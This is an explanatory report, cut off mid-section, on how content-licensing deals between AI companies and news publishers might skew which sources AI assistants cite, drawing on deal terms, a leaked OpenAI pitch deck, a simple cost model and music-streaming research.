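# How commercial content deals could skew what AI assistants tell users

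## AI assistants, content deals and what counts as a skewed answer

AI assistants are chatbots and AI search tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity, that answer questions in prose. Many of their answers draw on the work of newspapers, magazines and other publishers. A content deal is a contract under which an AI company pays, in money or in kind, to use a publisher's content. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) put the number of licensing deals between AI companies and rights holders of all kinds at about 280 in April 2026. Most publishers have no such contract. A publisher that has one is a partner only of the AI company that signed it. The Washington Post, for example, signed with OpenAI in 2025, which makes it a partner for ChatGPT but not for Gemini.

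The deals give AI companies a commercial tie to some of the sources their assistants choose from. Assistants might then fetch, link to and repeat their partners more than users' interests warrant. But they might also use partners more because those partners publish better material. Even a small effect would reach many people, since OpenAI alone had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). If each of them asked one question a week, and deals altered one answer in a thousand, 1.2 million people would read an altered answer every week.

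### Memory, retrieval and the short list of sources

An assistant can answer some questions, such as what the capital of Peru is, from memory, meaning what its language model absorbed from a large body of text during training. Memory stops at the date when training data collection stopped, leaving a gap that tends to run up to six months, according to Martin Alderson of the consultancy Catch Metrics in Digiday's *WTF is AI ‘grounding’ licensing, and why do publishers say it matters*. For anything newer, or anything that needs checking, the assistant relies on retrieval, which means it fetches pages or excerpts first and writes the answer from them. ChatGPT typically rewrites a user's question into one or more targeted queries for outside search providers, and may send narrower ones after the first results come back, according to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*. The finished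 answer may carry citations, which are links to the sources that support particular statements. An answer from memory usually has none, because the model keeps no record of which document each piece of information came from.

AI search systems typically cite only a few sources per answer. In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, Yang (2025) analysed about 65,000 responses from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google models, collected on a site where users compare two AI search systems side by side. The responses contained some 366,000 citations, or between five and six each. Only 9% of the citations went to news sources, roughly one for every two responses, so an answer often cites one news source or none. A small number of outlets received most of the news citations.

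A page of search results also has limited room, but the user chooses which results to read, whereas an assistant chooses the sources itself. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) compared AI answers on Google with traditional results for the same queries and found that the AI answers linked more to the thousand most-visited websites and less to the rest of the web. Users do not often look for what is missing. The paper cites a Pew analysis from July 2025 in which people clicked a traditional Google result in 8% of visits when an AI summary appeared and 15% when none did. This is an association, and summaries may appear mostly on questions that need no click. The paper also cites a large experiment in which adding references to AI search results raised readers' trust in the results, even when the references were wrong, so the choice of source can influence users who will mostly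 never open it.

### Training rights, display licences and advertisements

Publishers can sell AI companies two kinds of rights. Training rights let a company feed articles into a model so that it learns from them in bulk, which may leave no visible trace of any particular article. A display licence lets the company quote, summarise and link to content in its answers. The trade also calls this "grounding" or "RAG" (retrieval-augmented generation), among other names. Aaron Rubin, a lawyer who works on such contracts, gave Digiday a practical test for telling the two apart, which is whether the content appears in the output with a credit and a link back.

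The Washington Post's contract appears to license display only. The Post's announcement, which OpenAI (2025) republished, provides for summaries, quotes and links in ChatGPT "in response to relevant questions" and does not mention training. The New York Times, as Digiday reported, sold Amazon the right both to use summaries and short excerpts in products such as Alexa and to train its own models on the material. The legal guide Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) notes that licences for training routinely add the right to display summaries.

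The display licence matters more than the training licence for the question of favouritism. It concerns a named source in a particular answer, where a user can see the source and might act on it. Any effect a training licence has on a model's output is spread thinly over everything the model writes, and would be very hard to trace to one newspaper.

A display licence permits the assistant to show the Post's work but need not require it to. Yet according to the same announcement, ChatGPT "will highlight" the Post's journalism across politics, business, technology and other subjects. That could be a loose description of what users will see or a commitment to give the paper prominence, and the public wording does not make clear which.

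A content deal is still not an advertisement, although both involve money connected to an assistant's answers. An advertiser pays the AI company for space. OpenAI sells advertisements in ChatGPT, and its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) says that they are always clearly labelled, are separate from the answers and do not influence them. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* calls this principle "answer independence". Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote in a post quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent* that "we will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you".

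In a content deal, by contrast, the AI company pays the publisher, and the publisher's material goes inside the answer. Altman's promise, read literally, does not cover this case, because OpenAI is paying money rather than accepting it. The labels do not cover it either. OpenAI promises attribution in its announcements, but attribution only shows users who wrote an article, not that OpenAI has a contract with the publisher.

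AI companies have an honest reason to pay for journalism, which is that it improves their answers. OpenAI's head of media partnerships gave that reason when the Post signed, and a deal should not be assumed to be a disguised advertisement. But the fact that the AI company pays the publisher is weaker protection against skewed answers than it seems. A publisher that wants readers could accept a lower fee in exchange for prominence, which would amount to paying for placement. Deals can also include things other than cash. When OpenAI announced its partnership with the Guardian, the public terms were extended summaries in ChatGPT, with attribution and links, and the Guardian's adoption of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for companies. Outsiders cannot tell how the two sides valued any of this.

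### Skew and harmful skew

From here on, "skew" means a difference between the answer an assistant gives and the one it would give if no deal existed. The test is whether the assistant would use the same source and wording without the deal.

Skew in this sense is narrower than bias in general. An assistant with no deals could still favour big outlets, English-language outlets, or outlets that agree with each other. For example, Aral and colleagues found a preference for the most-visited sites. That may have nothing to do with contracts, since popular sites are easy to find and many other pages link to them. Such a preference may deserve criticism, but it is skew only to the extent that it would shrink or disappear without the deals.

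A deal could change which source an AI assistant's answer cites, what the answer tells the user, or both. Neither change necessarily leaves the user worse off. Skew is harmful when it leaves the user worse informed or worse served.

An invented case shows how these can differ. After a week of contamination in the town of Harwick, a resident asks an assistant, "Is the tap water safe to drink again?" Two newspapers have covered the story: the Courier, a national paper with a content deal, and the Harwick Gazette, a local paper without one.

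Suppose first that both papers have reprinted the water company's notice that the supply is safe. Without the deal, the assistant would have linked to the Gazette, but with it, the assistant links to the Courier. The answer is skewed because the deal changed the citation, even though the resident learns the same thing either way. The Gazette loses a possible reader, and if that happened often enough to close the paper, the people of Harwick would eventually be worse informed.

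Now suppose that the Courier sent a reporter who obtained the laboratory results, and that the assistant can read the paywalled article only because of the licence. The answer warns households with infants to wait for a second test. Without the deal, the assistant would have relied on the company's notice alone. Both the citations and the content of the answer have shifted towards the partner, and the resident is better off. Someone who measured favouritism by counting citations would still count this as a case of it.

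In the third version, the Courier reports on Tuesday that the water is safe, and the Gazette reports on Wednesday that streets east of the river must keep boiling theirs. The assistant receives the Courier's full text in a tidy format, under a licence. The Gazette's page loads slowly and comes with no permission to summarise it, so the software skips it. The assistant tells a resident east of the river that the water is safe, with a link to a respected newspaper, and the resident drinks the water.

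Nobody in that last version decided to favour the Courier. An engineer preferred text that arrives whole, and a lawyer preferred text the company has permission to use. The same convenience produced the good outcome with the laboratory results and the bad one with the boiling notice. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) treats licences as a protection for AI search companies against copyright claims, and argues that the disparity leaves small and medium-sized sites struggling to earn money from their content or to protect it. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) says of technology platforms and the press that the dynamic "does not require bad intent to produce bad outcomes". It also observes that direct deals go mostly to publishers with national or global names, while local newspapers are effectively absent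 from the market. The Gazette is therefore typical, and the absence of such papers probably hurts most on questions about a particular town.

Users' ratings are a poor guide to whether a skewed answer is harmful. In Yang's data, neither the quality nor the political leaning of the cited news sources significantly affected which responses people preferred. The Harwick resident would probably have rated the third answer as highly as the second. To judge whether a skew is harmful, someone has to compare the answer with the facts or with a better answer available at the time.

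### Why the no-deal answer is hard to observe

A skewed answer is defined by comparison with the answer the assistant would have given without a content deal. Once the deal is in force, nobody receives that answer.

It isn't obvious what ChatGPT would have answered without the deal. A website doesn't need a contract to appear there, since OpenAI says a site becomes eligible by admitting the company's search crawler, the program that collects pages. If the Post had never signed but had left its site open, ChatGPT might cite it about as often as it does now, and the deal would have changed little. If the Post had instead blocked the crawler or sued, its articles might be missing altogether, in which case the deal accounts for nearly every citation the paper gets. Any estimate of skew therefore depends on a guess about what the publisher would otherwise have done, and researchers should state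 that guess. The estimate also depends on whether they imagine removing one contract or all of them, because partners compete with one another for the same few links.

An AI company could partly test whether a deal skews its assistant's answers by switching off the partner's feed, or any instruction to feature the partner, for a random share of questions and comparing the results. It would have to repeat each question many times, because assistants often give different answers to identical questions. Outsiders can't run this experiment, and the contracts are confidential. OpenAI's help page attributes its ranking only to "multiple factors" meant to help users find relevant and reliable information, which leaves open whether partnership is one of them.

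Outsiders can compare partners with other publishers, or compare answers from before and after a deal. The first comparison is difficult because AI companies choose famous publishers to sign with, and an assistant would probably cite famous publishers often even without a deal. In the second, other changes over the same period could also affect the answers.

Aral and colleagues faced a similar problem in a study unrelated to content deals. They put the same 12,000 queries to Google in 2024 and 2025, so changes in users' habits could not explain any difference in the results. The share of Covid queries that received an AI answer rose from 1% to over 66%. They interpreted the jump as an unannounced change in Google's policy that followed a change of government in Washington. But their design cannot distinguish a decision by Google from an improvement in its technology, a limit they acknowledge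 for the increases in general. Similarly, when a newspaper gains citations in the months after it signs a contract, the cause could be the contract, another decision by the AI company or an improvement in its technology.

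## What the deals contain: payments, feeds and promises about display

The contracts would show whether an AI company has promised a publisher a place in its answers, but almost none of them are public. Outsiders rely on press releases, executives' remarks, news reports based on unnamed sources and one leaked sales presentation. These sources make it fairly clear who has signed with whom, but they contain less complete information about the sums and very little about what an AI company must do with the articles.

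### The market in late 2026

The number of deals depends on what one counts. Rob Kelly, who follows licensing at Media & the Machine, had logged 99 by September 2026, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). Everything-PR, a public relations site, lists more than 40 with publishers and platforms. The figure of about 280 given earlier includes deals with rights holders of every kind. Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026), in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, compiled 73 public deals for data ranging from hospital records to stock photographs. Of these, 26 concerned news, and OpenAI was the buyer in 24. They found no published price for 57 of the 73 and warn that their list probably misses many private contracts and over-represents large, English-language and American deals.

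OpenAI's partners include The Washington Post, News Corp, The Guardian, the Financial Times, Axel Springer, Le Monde, Condé Nast, Hearst and Vox Media (Tobitt, 2026, *OpenAI not planning to share advertising revenue with publishers*). Meta, which started later, signed seven deals in December 2025 with publishers including CNN, Fox News, People Inc. and USA Today, and has since added News Corp and Condé Nast (Davies, 2026, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*). On 30 November 2026 Apple announced more than 20 partners for its assistant Siri AI, ranging from the BBC and the Associated Press to Newsmax and The Tennessean (Scire, 2026, *Apple will pay publishers to feature news in Siri AI answers*).

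Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, went the longest without paying a news publisher. It reportedly signed its first such deal, with the Associated Press, just before the American midterm elections of November 2026. Ehsan (2026) relays the report from the trade magazine Adweek in *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*. The deal covered polling data for Election Night, and neither side disclosed the price or length.

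Many publishers are partners of several AI companies. Condé Nast has deals with OpenAI, Meta and Apple, and the Associated Press has sold to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Apple. This overlap makes it harder to detect skew by comparing one assistant's partners with another's, because the best-known publishers are often partners of both.

Pachal wrote in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* (October 2026) that the big agreements seemed to be slowing down. One publishing executive had said that talks with AI companies had almost stopped. Apple's announcement and Meta's deal with Condé Nast became public a month later, so the slowdown was at least uneven.

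The table lists some of the better-known values for news deals. The Wall Street Journal first reported most of them, and none comes from a published contract.

| AI company | Publisher | Reported value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | News Corp | $250 million over five years | The Media Copilot |
| Meta | News Corp | Up to $50 million a year for three years | Davies |
| Google | The New York Times | $100 million | The Media Copilot |
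| Amazon | The New York Times | $20 million to $25 million a year | The Wall Street Journal |
| OpenAI | Dotdash Meredith (now People Inc.) | At least $16 million a year | Adweek |
| OpenAI | Axel Springer | $20 million or more | Jia and colleagues |

These deals add little to a large publisher's revenue but substantially to its profit. News Corp's two deals would bring in at most about $25 million a quarter, roughly 1% of the $2.28 billion in quarterly revenue it reported in November 2026. But Kelly argues that licensing income is close to pure profit, since the publisher has already paid for the journalism, and News Corp's net income for the same quarter was $215 million.

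Company accounts rarely show what each partner pays. Davies reports that People Inc. told investors Meta and Apple News contributed significantly to its $52.7 million of "licensing and other" revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The company did not break the figure down by partner, so shareholders cannot tell how much Meta paid.

It can be hard to tell whether Google has a content deal with a publisher. Its first AI agreements with publishers, announced in December 2025, do not mention licensing, as Tobitt (2026) notes in *Who's suing AI and who's signing*. Google presented them as extensions of existing commercial partnerships, which mostly fall under Google News Showcase, its free news service. In October 2026, Reach, which owns the Mirror and the Express in Britain, gave Google "enhanced content rights" in a deal that also supports AI experiments, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *Reach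 signs Google AI partnership for UK and Irish news content*.

The purpose of one payment in Belgium is disputed. Cochez (2026), in *Mediahuis ontving via geheime deal 40 miljoen euro van Google*, reported on an internal document showing that the publisher Mediahuis had a secret €40 million deal with Google, meant to compensate for copyright infringement by AI bots. Mediahuis replied that the money covered only the use of articles in News Showcase. In a follow-up, *Mediahuis doet waarheid over deal met Google geweld aan* (2026), Cochez wrote that this reply contradicts the document. A researcher sorting publishers into partners and non-partners would have to decide which account to accept.

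### Forms of payment

Many of the known deals appear to pay a fixed fee, however often the assistant uses the articles. Jon Roberts, People Inc.'s chief innovation officer, has called its agreement with Meta an "all-you-can-eat flat access deal". Jia and colleagues found that news licences often paid a lump sum. They cited deals with the Associated Press, News Corp, Axel Springer and Dotdash Meredith, and saw no public sign that payments to any of the four rose with use.

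For a usage fee, the two sides have to agree on what counts as usage. Some early schemes charged for each crawl, or each time a bot collected a page. The industry has since moved towards paying only when content contributes to an answer. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare made that switch in July 2026, and Google and Microsoft are testing similar models, according to Pachal.

Publishers' income depends heavily on whether a deal pays per crawl or per use. Pachal cites research by the firm AirOps, covering more than 548,000 pages, in which only about 15% of what ChatGPT retrieved appeared in the final answers. If an assistant fetched 100 articles at that rate, a fee per crawl would apply to all 100 and a fee per use to about 15. Under a fee per use, the publishers of the other 85 would get nothing, even though, as Pachal points out, those articles might still have shaped the answer.

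Microsoft's Publisher Content Marketplace is meant to let publishers sell this way without negotiating one large contract. The Associated Press, USA Today Co. and People Inc. signed up as launch partners, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Amazon has a usage-based deal with Reach for its Nova models and its Alexa assistant.

Apple's budget for paying publishers is fixed. It pays them from a pool of money it has set aside, based on how much of their content it uses, according to two people quoted in The Information's *Apple Pays Publishers From a Revenue Pool*. In August 2026, iClarified's *Apple in Talks to Pay Publishers for Siri AI News Access [Report]* (2026) relayed a report that the budget could reach nine figures. Suppose the pool is $100 million and Apple divides it in proportion to use. A publisher with 5% of the uses would receive $5 million. If Siri AI then used every publisher's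 content twice as much, each payment would stay the same, because a publisher can earn more only by increasing its share of the uses.

The AI search company Perplexity has tried three kinds of deal with publishers in about two years. In 2024 it launched a programme that gave publishers a share of advertising revenue, after a month of headlines that, according to Nieman Lab, had effectively accused it of theft. Perplexity later removed ads over concerns that they could damage trust, which left no such revenue to share. It also signed a licence with Gannett, now USA Today Co., and a "content partnership" with Le Monde. Then it set up a $42.5 million pool for publishers under a subscription called Comet Plus, named after its web browser. According to Columbia Journalism Review, the pool rewards visits by people using the browser, appearances in its AI search results, and use by its AI agent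 when it carries out a task.

Another company, ProRata, promises publishers 50% of the advertising revenue from answers that use their content. As far as Kelly knew, it had not paid its publishers anything as of September 2026. Varun Shetty, OpenAI's vice president of media partnerships, said in June 2026 that the company did not plan to share its revenue from advertisements in ChatGPT "at this point."

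Some of the payment is not cash. As part of a three-year deal, OpenAI funded local Axios newsrooms in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville, according to Digiday's *A timeline of the major deals between publishers and AI tech companies in 2025*. Dotdash Meredith got OpenAI's tools for its advertising system, D/Cipher, according to Columbia Journalism Review. The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, reported that the value of News Corp's deal with OpenAI included credits for OpenAI's technology as well as cash. The headline figure of $250 million may therefore overstate how much cash News Corp receives.

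Yelp, the review site, has a deal with OpenAI that includes a button for requesting a quote, so a ChatGPT user looking for a plumber can become a customer lead for Yelp without leaving the answer. Kelly calls this licensing content to commerce, and expects The New York Times to settle its lawsuit against OpenAI on similar terms, with subscriptions, games and recipes for sale inside the answer. Such placement may be the form of payment in kind that matters most for favouritism, because the button is worth something to Yelp only if ChatGPT shows it.

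A few deals end lawsuits. The Brazilian newspaper Folha de S.Paulo dropped its case against OpenAI in May 2026 in return for a commercial agreement, the first reported settlement of its kind according to Everything-PR. The price of such a deal can include a fee for future articles, compensation for past copying and the savings from avoiding a trial, so it is a poor guide to how much the AI company values the articles for use in answers.

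### The leaked Preferred Publisher Program

The most explicit known offer of prominence is in a pitch deck that OpenAI used with publishers. Adweek's *Leaked Deck Reveals OpenAI's Pitch on Publisher Partnerships* reported on the leaked deck in May 2024. The deck described a Preferred Publisher Program, open only to "select, high-quality editorial partners", which was supposed to help ChatGPT users discover and engage with publishers' brands and content. Members would receive priority placement, "richer brand expression" in conversations, more prominent links and a financial offer.

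Brand expression seems to have meant the design of links and quotations. Glide Publishing Platform, a supplier of publishing software, described three formats, which were a branded link that appears when the reader hovers over the text, a link anchored in the answer, and a boxed quotation with a link. All three linked to the original source, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI thinks it knows what media is "high quality"*. The deck included an estimate that about a quarter of users were using ChatGPT like a web browser, and OpenAI expected most to do so eventually.

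The financial offer had two parts. "Guaranteed value" was a licence payment for access to the publisher's back catalogue. "Variable value" depended on "display success", the deck's term for a metric based on how many users engaged with the publisher's linked or displayed content. OpenAI would pay the sum of the two each year and in return would get current articles as well as the archive. One executive told Adweek that the programme was "more about scraping than training", since OpenAI had presumably already trained on the archives and now needed fresh material to answer questions about current events.

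The Decoder named the Associated Press, Axel Springer, the Financial Times, Le Monde and Dotdash Meredith as members. Jia and colleagues include three of these publishers in their examples of lump-sum deals. Both accounts can be right, because a guaranteed part and a variable part combined into one annual payment would look much like a fixed fee to outsiders. Some deals that appear to be fixed-fee may therefore include a payment for display, and OpenAI largely controls how much a publisher's content is displayed.

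OpenAI disputed the story. A representative told Adweek that its confidential documents were "for discussion purposes only" and that the reporting contained "a number of mischaracterizations and outdated information". In the statement, which Glide Publishing Platform reprinted, the representative did not deny that the documents were genuine or identify a particular error. Still, a pitch deck is an opening offer, so the signed contracts could differ from it on every point.

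"Priority placement" is also ambiguous. It could mean that ChatGPT would be more likely to use members as sources, which would skew its citations and possibly the content of its answers. It could also mean that ChatGPT would choose sources as before but display members' links more prominently, which would mainly affect who gets the clicks. Adweek's summary of the deck fits either reading.

OpenAI has since come close to renouncing the stronger meaning. When it launched ChatGPT search in autumn 2024, OpenAI's Adam Fry told The Verge that publishing partners "won't be automatically given higher priority in queries" (quoted in Poynter, 2024). This is the most direct public statement on the subject and deserves some weight, but the word "automatically" leaves room for partners to gain priority in other ways, such as by supplying cleaner text or through a rule for certain topics.

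### Feeds and public promises about display

The announcements that followed the deals promise less than the deck did. Axel Springer's December 2023 announcement said that ChatGPT users would receive summaries of selected articles, including some normally behind a paywall, with attribution and links. The May 2024 announcement said that OpenAI had permission to display News Corp's content in response to users' questions. The Washington Post's April 2025 announcement was firmer, saying that ChatGPT "will display" the paper's work in response to relevant questions. None of the three specifies how often a partner must appear or whether it comes ahead of other sources.

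If the Post's wording binds OpenAI, someone has to decide which questions count as relevant, and a broad interpretation would favour the Post. The full contract may well define "relevant".

Attribution and links do not clearly set partners apart. *OpenAI's 2026* (Arnould, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Shetty described proper citation and as many outgoing links as possible as "core non-negotiables" of ChatGPT search. He was addressing publishers in general, and added that any of them could opt out by blocking OpenAI's crawlers. If every publisher in ChatGPT gets a citation and a link, promising these to a partner offers it nothing special. Besides money, the partner could get longer summaries, a better format or more frequent use, but the public statements do not establish which.

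Other contracts are mainly about supplying content. In January 2025 Google said that the Associated Press would provide a real-time feed for Gemini, sending news as it is published. A feed gives the AI company material it might not get by crawling, but does not oblige the company to use any of it. Anthropic's arrangement linked supply and display more closely. Ehsan reports that Claude users who asked for the latest polling data on Election Night got answers credited to the Associated Press. This strongly favoured one partner on one kind of question, and quite possibly helped users, who wanted current numbers from a reliable source.

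Apple has promised that partners' past and real-time reporting "will be integrated" into Siri AI's answers, and that the answers will link to their sources. Scire tried the assistant on the day of the announcement. Asked about Boston, it linked to the homepages of The Boston Globe and two local television stations, none of them on Apple's list of partners. For the day's top news, it gave a Yahoo News link to an article from USA Today Co., a partner, and a link to a roundup from a site called DailyAI. It gave no links for the three stories it ranked highest from the weekend. A few questions on one day cannot show how Apple will treat its partners later, but the deals had evidently not yet pushed other sources out.

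### Who gets a deal

At a publishers' congress in Marseille in June 2026, the moderator told Shetty that most of the publishers present had no deal and might never have one. Tobitt reports that Shetty said OpenAI had started with countries where many people used ChatGPT. It wanted relationships with "at least a few trusted quality publishers" in each before launching search there. It also sought publishers that wanted a "deep strategic" relationship and would build OpenAI's technology into their own organisations. He conceded that many people in the room probably fit that description, but said OpenAI had to prioritise.

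The first of these criteria plausibly relates to users' interests, because a search product with no good newspaper in a major market would serve them badly. But a newspaper's willingness to adopt OpenAI's software is no evidence that its reporting is accurate. To the extent that this willingness decides who becomes a partner, any advantage partners have in answers goes partly to newspapers that are good customers of OpenAI.

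Madhav Chinnappa, a former Google executive, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI appeared to sign one licensing deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. He said Google signed a handful more, while Amazon and Microsoft tried marketplaces. OpenAI has several partners in both the United States and Britain, so his description of its deals is wrong for those countries, but it may fit smaller ones better. If so, any skew there would favour a single company, often the market leader.

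Small publishers have little to bargain with. According to The Media Copilot, big publishers have lawyers and small ones mostly want to be discovered, while those in the middle have neither advantage. A credible threat to sue probably helps too, but a local weekly cannot easily make one. Jia and colleagues think several of the deals they studied were hedges against lawsuits.

Much of what small publishers produce also has close substitutes. Brian Morrissey of the Rebooting argues that even if a site has the world's best enchilada recipe, the AI only needs one (Pachal, 2026, *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price*). The argument is weaker for local news, where one reporter may be the only source on a council meeting. But few people ask about any one council, so the AI company loses little by going without its coverage.

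Some publishers have tried to bargain together. IAC, then the parent company of Dotdash Meredith, tried to form a coalition, but it collapsed because of "conflicting business incentives within the industry", according to an Axios report quoted in Columbia Journalism Review. Dotdash Meredith later signed with OpenAI on its own.

Smaller publishers might get deals through marketplaces and pools, because they could join on standard terms. Apple says it expects to add regional publishers, and its first list includes local papers, although those named belong to USA Today Co. Shetty said in January 2026 that OpenAI was not exploring content marketplaces or payment for crawling, and that he expected personalisation to bring more niche publishers into ChatGPT's answers instead. A small newspaper that lets OpenAI's crawler in may gain readers, but without a deal it gets no licence fee when ChatGPT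 uses its work.

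## How payment terms change which source is cheapest to use

A content deal can push an assistant towards a partner's articles or away from them, depending largely on what the AI company pays to use one more article. An extra article costs the company nothing under a fixed fee but adds to the bill under a usage fee, in which case the company saves money whenever the assistant answers from another source.

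### A simple choice rule

Suppose an assistant needs one source for an answer. A company that cares only about its own gain would pick the source with the highest value of

v·q − c + b

Here q is the chance that the source satisfies the user, v is what a satisfied user is worth to the company, and c is the usage fee. b is any other gain from showing a partner, such as keeping a promise about display or making a lawsuit less likely. For an outsider (a source with no deal), c and b are both zero.

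Suppose, using invented numbers, that a satisfied user is worth 5 cents to the company (v). A partner with a 0.80 chance of satisfying the user (q) is worth 4.0 cents, and an outsider with a q of 0.84 is worth 4.2 cents, so the company uses the outsider. If the company has promised to display the partner's content a certain amount, and each appearance is worth 0.3 cents towards keeping that promise, the partner's total rises to 4.3 cents and the company uses the partner instead. It gives up 0.2 cents of user value to gain 0.3 cents towards the promise. Over 100 such questions, about four more users are left unsatisfied.

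A usage fee works in the other direction, against the partner. Suppose the qualities are swapped, so that the partner is now the better source, and it charges 0.5 cents per use. The fee lowers the partner's total to 3.7 cents, below the outsider's 4.0, so the assistant uses the worse source. Someone counting citations would find no favouritism toward the partner, although the deal has made the answer worse.

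| Terms of the deal | Partner (cents) | Outsider (cents) | Source used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee, no gain from display | 5 × 0.80 = 4.0 | 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 | Outsider |
| Fixed fee, gain of 0.3 from display | 4.0 + 0.3 = 4.3 | 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 | Partner |
| Usage fee of 0.5 | 5 × 0.84 − 0.5 = 3.7 | 5 × 0.80 = 4.0 | Outsider |

In general, the partner wins if its q exceeds the outsider's by more than (c − b)/v. With the display promise, the partner can win even if its q is almost 6 percentage points lower than the outsider's, while with the usage fee its q must be more than 10 points higher. If a satisfied user were worth 50 cents instead of 5, these margins would shrink to 0.6 points and 1 point. Payment terms should therefore matter most when a question is worth little to the company or when the sources are nearly equal.

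In the rule, q is the chance of satisfying the user, which can differ from the chance of being right, as it did for the Harwick resident with the unsafe tap water.

The rule does not include the amount of a fixed fee. When c and b are both zero, a partner such as The Wall Street Journal competes with free pages on quality alone. The deal may still raise the Journal's q by giving the assistant access to paywalled articles.

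Some contracts may give the company reasons both to show a publisher and to avoid showing it. In a leaked pitch deck, OpenAI offered publishers priority placement, which suggests a positive b, and a payment that rose with display, which is a positive c. If b were 0.3 cents and c were 0.5, the company would lose 0.2 cents each time it showed a publisher it had promised to prioritise.

Apple pays its partners from a fixed pool, so c, the added cost of each use, is zero. This arrangement gives it no reason to avoid its partners or to prefer one over another.

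Small publishers could do badly if they are paid on different terms from large ones. *Pay-Per-Crawl Pricing for AI* (2026) argues that bulk deals do not scale to the many small publishers. It considers charging for each access, which Cloudflare and Tollbit already make possible, perhaps alongside bulk licences for the largest publishers. Under that mix, an AI company would pay nothing extra for the next article from a national newspaper but would pay a fee for the next one from a local newspaper. With the numbers above, a local paper with a q of 0.84 and a fee of 0.5 cents would lose to a national paper with a q of 0.80 and a fixed fee.

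A company that pays per crawl also pays for pages it doesn't use, because it is charged before it knows whether a page is useful. If 15% of retrieved pages reach the answer, as in the AirOps research on ChatGPT, a fee of 0.1 cents per retrieved page comes to about 0.67 cents per page that reaches the answer.

This analysis assumes that a company considers what each source costs when it ranks them, but the engineers who do the ranking may never see the contracts. Most of the evidence that platforms consider cost when choosing what content to show comes from music streaming.

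### Steering listeners towards cheaper music

Streaming services charge a flat subscription and typically pay record labels for each play, so the cost of a song matters to the service but not to the listener. *Streaming Platform and Strategic Recommendation Bias* (Bourreau and Gaudin, 2018) analyzes how a profit-seeking service would respond to these costs.

Their model has one service and two content providers, A and B. The service knows each listener's ideal mix, such as 60% A and 40% B. A listener who gets a different mix enjoys it less, and the loss grows with the square of the difference. Listeners subscribe only if the service is worth its price to them, so a service that distorts the mix has to charge less.

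Suppose first that the royalties are already set and B's are higher. The service then raises A's share of each listener's mix by Δ/(Δ + 2t), up to a maximum of 100% A, where Δ is the difference in royalties and t measures how much listeners mind a wrong mix. If a month of listening to B costs the service $1 more than a month of listening to A, and t is $2, A's share rises by 20 percentage points, so a listener who wants half A gets 70%. B's share of all listening falls from 50% to 32%. The service has to lower its subscription price by 8 cents but saves 18 cents per subscriber in royalties, so distorting the mix raises its profit.

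The outcome is different if the providers set their own royalties, knowing that the service can steer listeners. Each has a reason to undercut the other, and they end up charging the same rate, t. The service then gains nothing by distorting its recommendations, so it recommends everyone's ideal mix. If a month of the ideal mix is worth $10 to listeners and t is $2, each provider would charge $10 without the threat of steering and $2 with it. The threat fails to lower the price only if listeners mind a wrong mix so much that t exceeds the value of the service.

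An AI company could use the same threat to get cheaper licences, and a study of its citations would find no skew. But a publisher can cut its price in response only when the contract is up for negotiation. In the middle of a five-year deal, the better guide is the fixed-royalty case, in which the model predicts steering.

In 2014 the online radio company Pandora openly made such a bargain, agreeing to play more recordings from Merlin, a coalition of independent labels, in return for lower royalties. Pandora's effective royalty rate fell as it played more of Merlin's music. Pandora also ran experiments that steered listeners towards or away from particular labels. According to Bourreau and Gaudin, the steering had very little effect on how long people listened, and in most cases the effect was not statistically significant.

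Listeners can limit steering by searching for the music they want, if searching is easy enough. Readers of AI answers could also look for other sources, but few even click the links they get.

### Discounts in exchange for promotion

Spotify offers a similar deal as a standard product called Discovery Mode. A label picks songs to promote, and Spotify gives them extra weight in personalised playlists. In return, Spotify keeps a commission on the resulting plays, which amounts to a lower royalty. The label still receives its usual royalty when a listener deliberately chooses one of the songs.

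In *Dance to My Tune!*, Gambato and Sandrini (2025) modelled this arrangement with two labels. Listeners divide their time between choosing songs themselves, which takes effort, and leaving the choice to the service. The service can skew only the choices left to it. If it skews them too far, listeners put more effort into choosing for themselves, and the subscription is worth less to them.

A discount can lead a music service to favour one of two labels that charge the same royalty. Suppose both charge 1 cent per play, and the service loses 0.3 cents in subscription revenue for each play it steers from one label to the other. Without a discount, steering saves nothing on royalties. If one label takes 40% off the royalty for the extra plays, each of them costs 0.6 cents instead of 1. The service then saves 0.4 cents in royalties and loses 0.3 cents in revenue, so it gains 0.1 cents on each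 play it steers to that label.

Labels may also accept such a discount when it hurts them. A small label may already be getting extra plays because its music is cheap, and would rather keep earning the full rate on them. But if it refuses the discount, a bigger rival can accept it, and if the discount is deep enough, the service would then favour the rival's music. So the small label accepts, and can end up worse off than if Spotify had never made the offer.

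Publishers could be in the same position. If an AI company offered more citations in return for a lower usage fee, a newspaper that the assistant already cited often might agree simply to stop a competitor from taking its place. Its citations would then be much the same as before, but it would earn less from them.

Gambato and Sandrini nevertheless advise against a blanket ban on paid promotion, because it can help lesser-known artists find listeners. Their model takes the size of the discount as given, so it does not predict what discount Spotify would choose or what the labels could negotiate.

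### Fixed fees and the next negotiation

*Dynamic Recommendation Bias*, a Toulouse School of Economics working paper by Drugov and Jeon (2026), found that when royalties cause steering, replacing them with a lump sum solves the problem only if the two sides never have to negotiate again.

One study modeled a platform like Netflix, which owns some of its content and licenses the rest for fixed fees. In a single-period model, the platform has already paid the fees and collected the subscriptions by the time it recommends anything, so it gains nothing from a bad recommendation. Subscribers also pay most for a service they expect to be unbiased, so the platform earns the most when its recommendations are unbiased.

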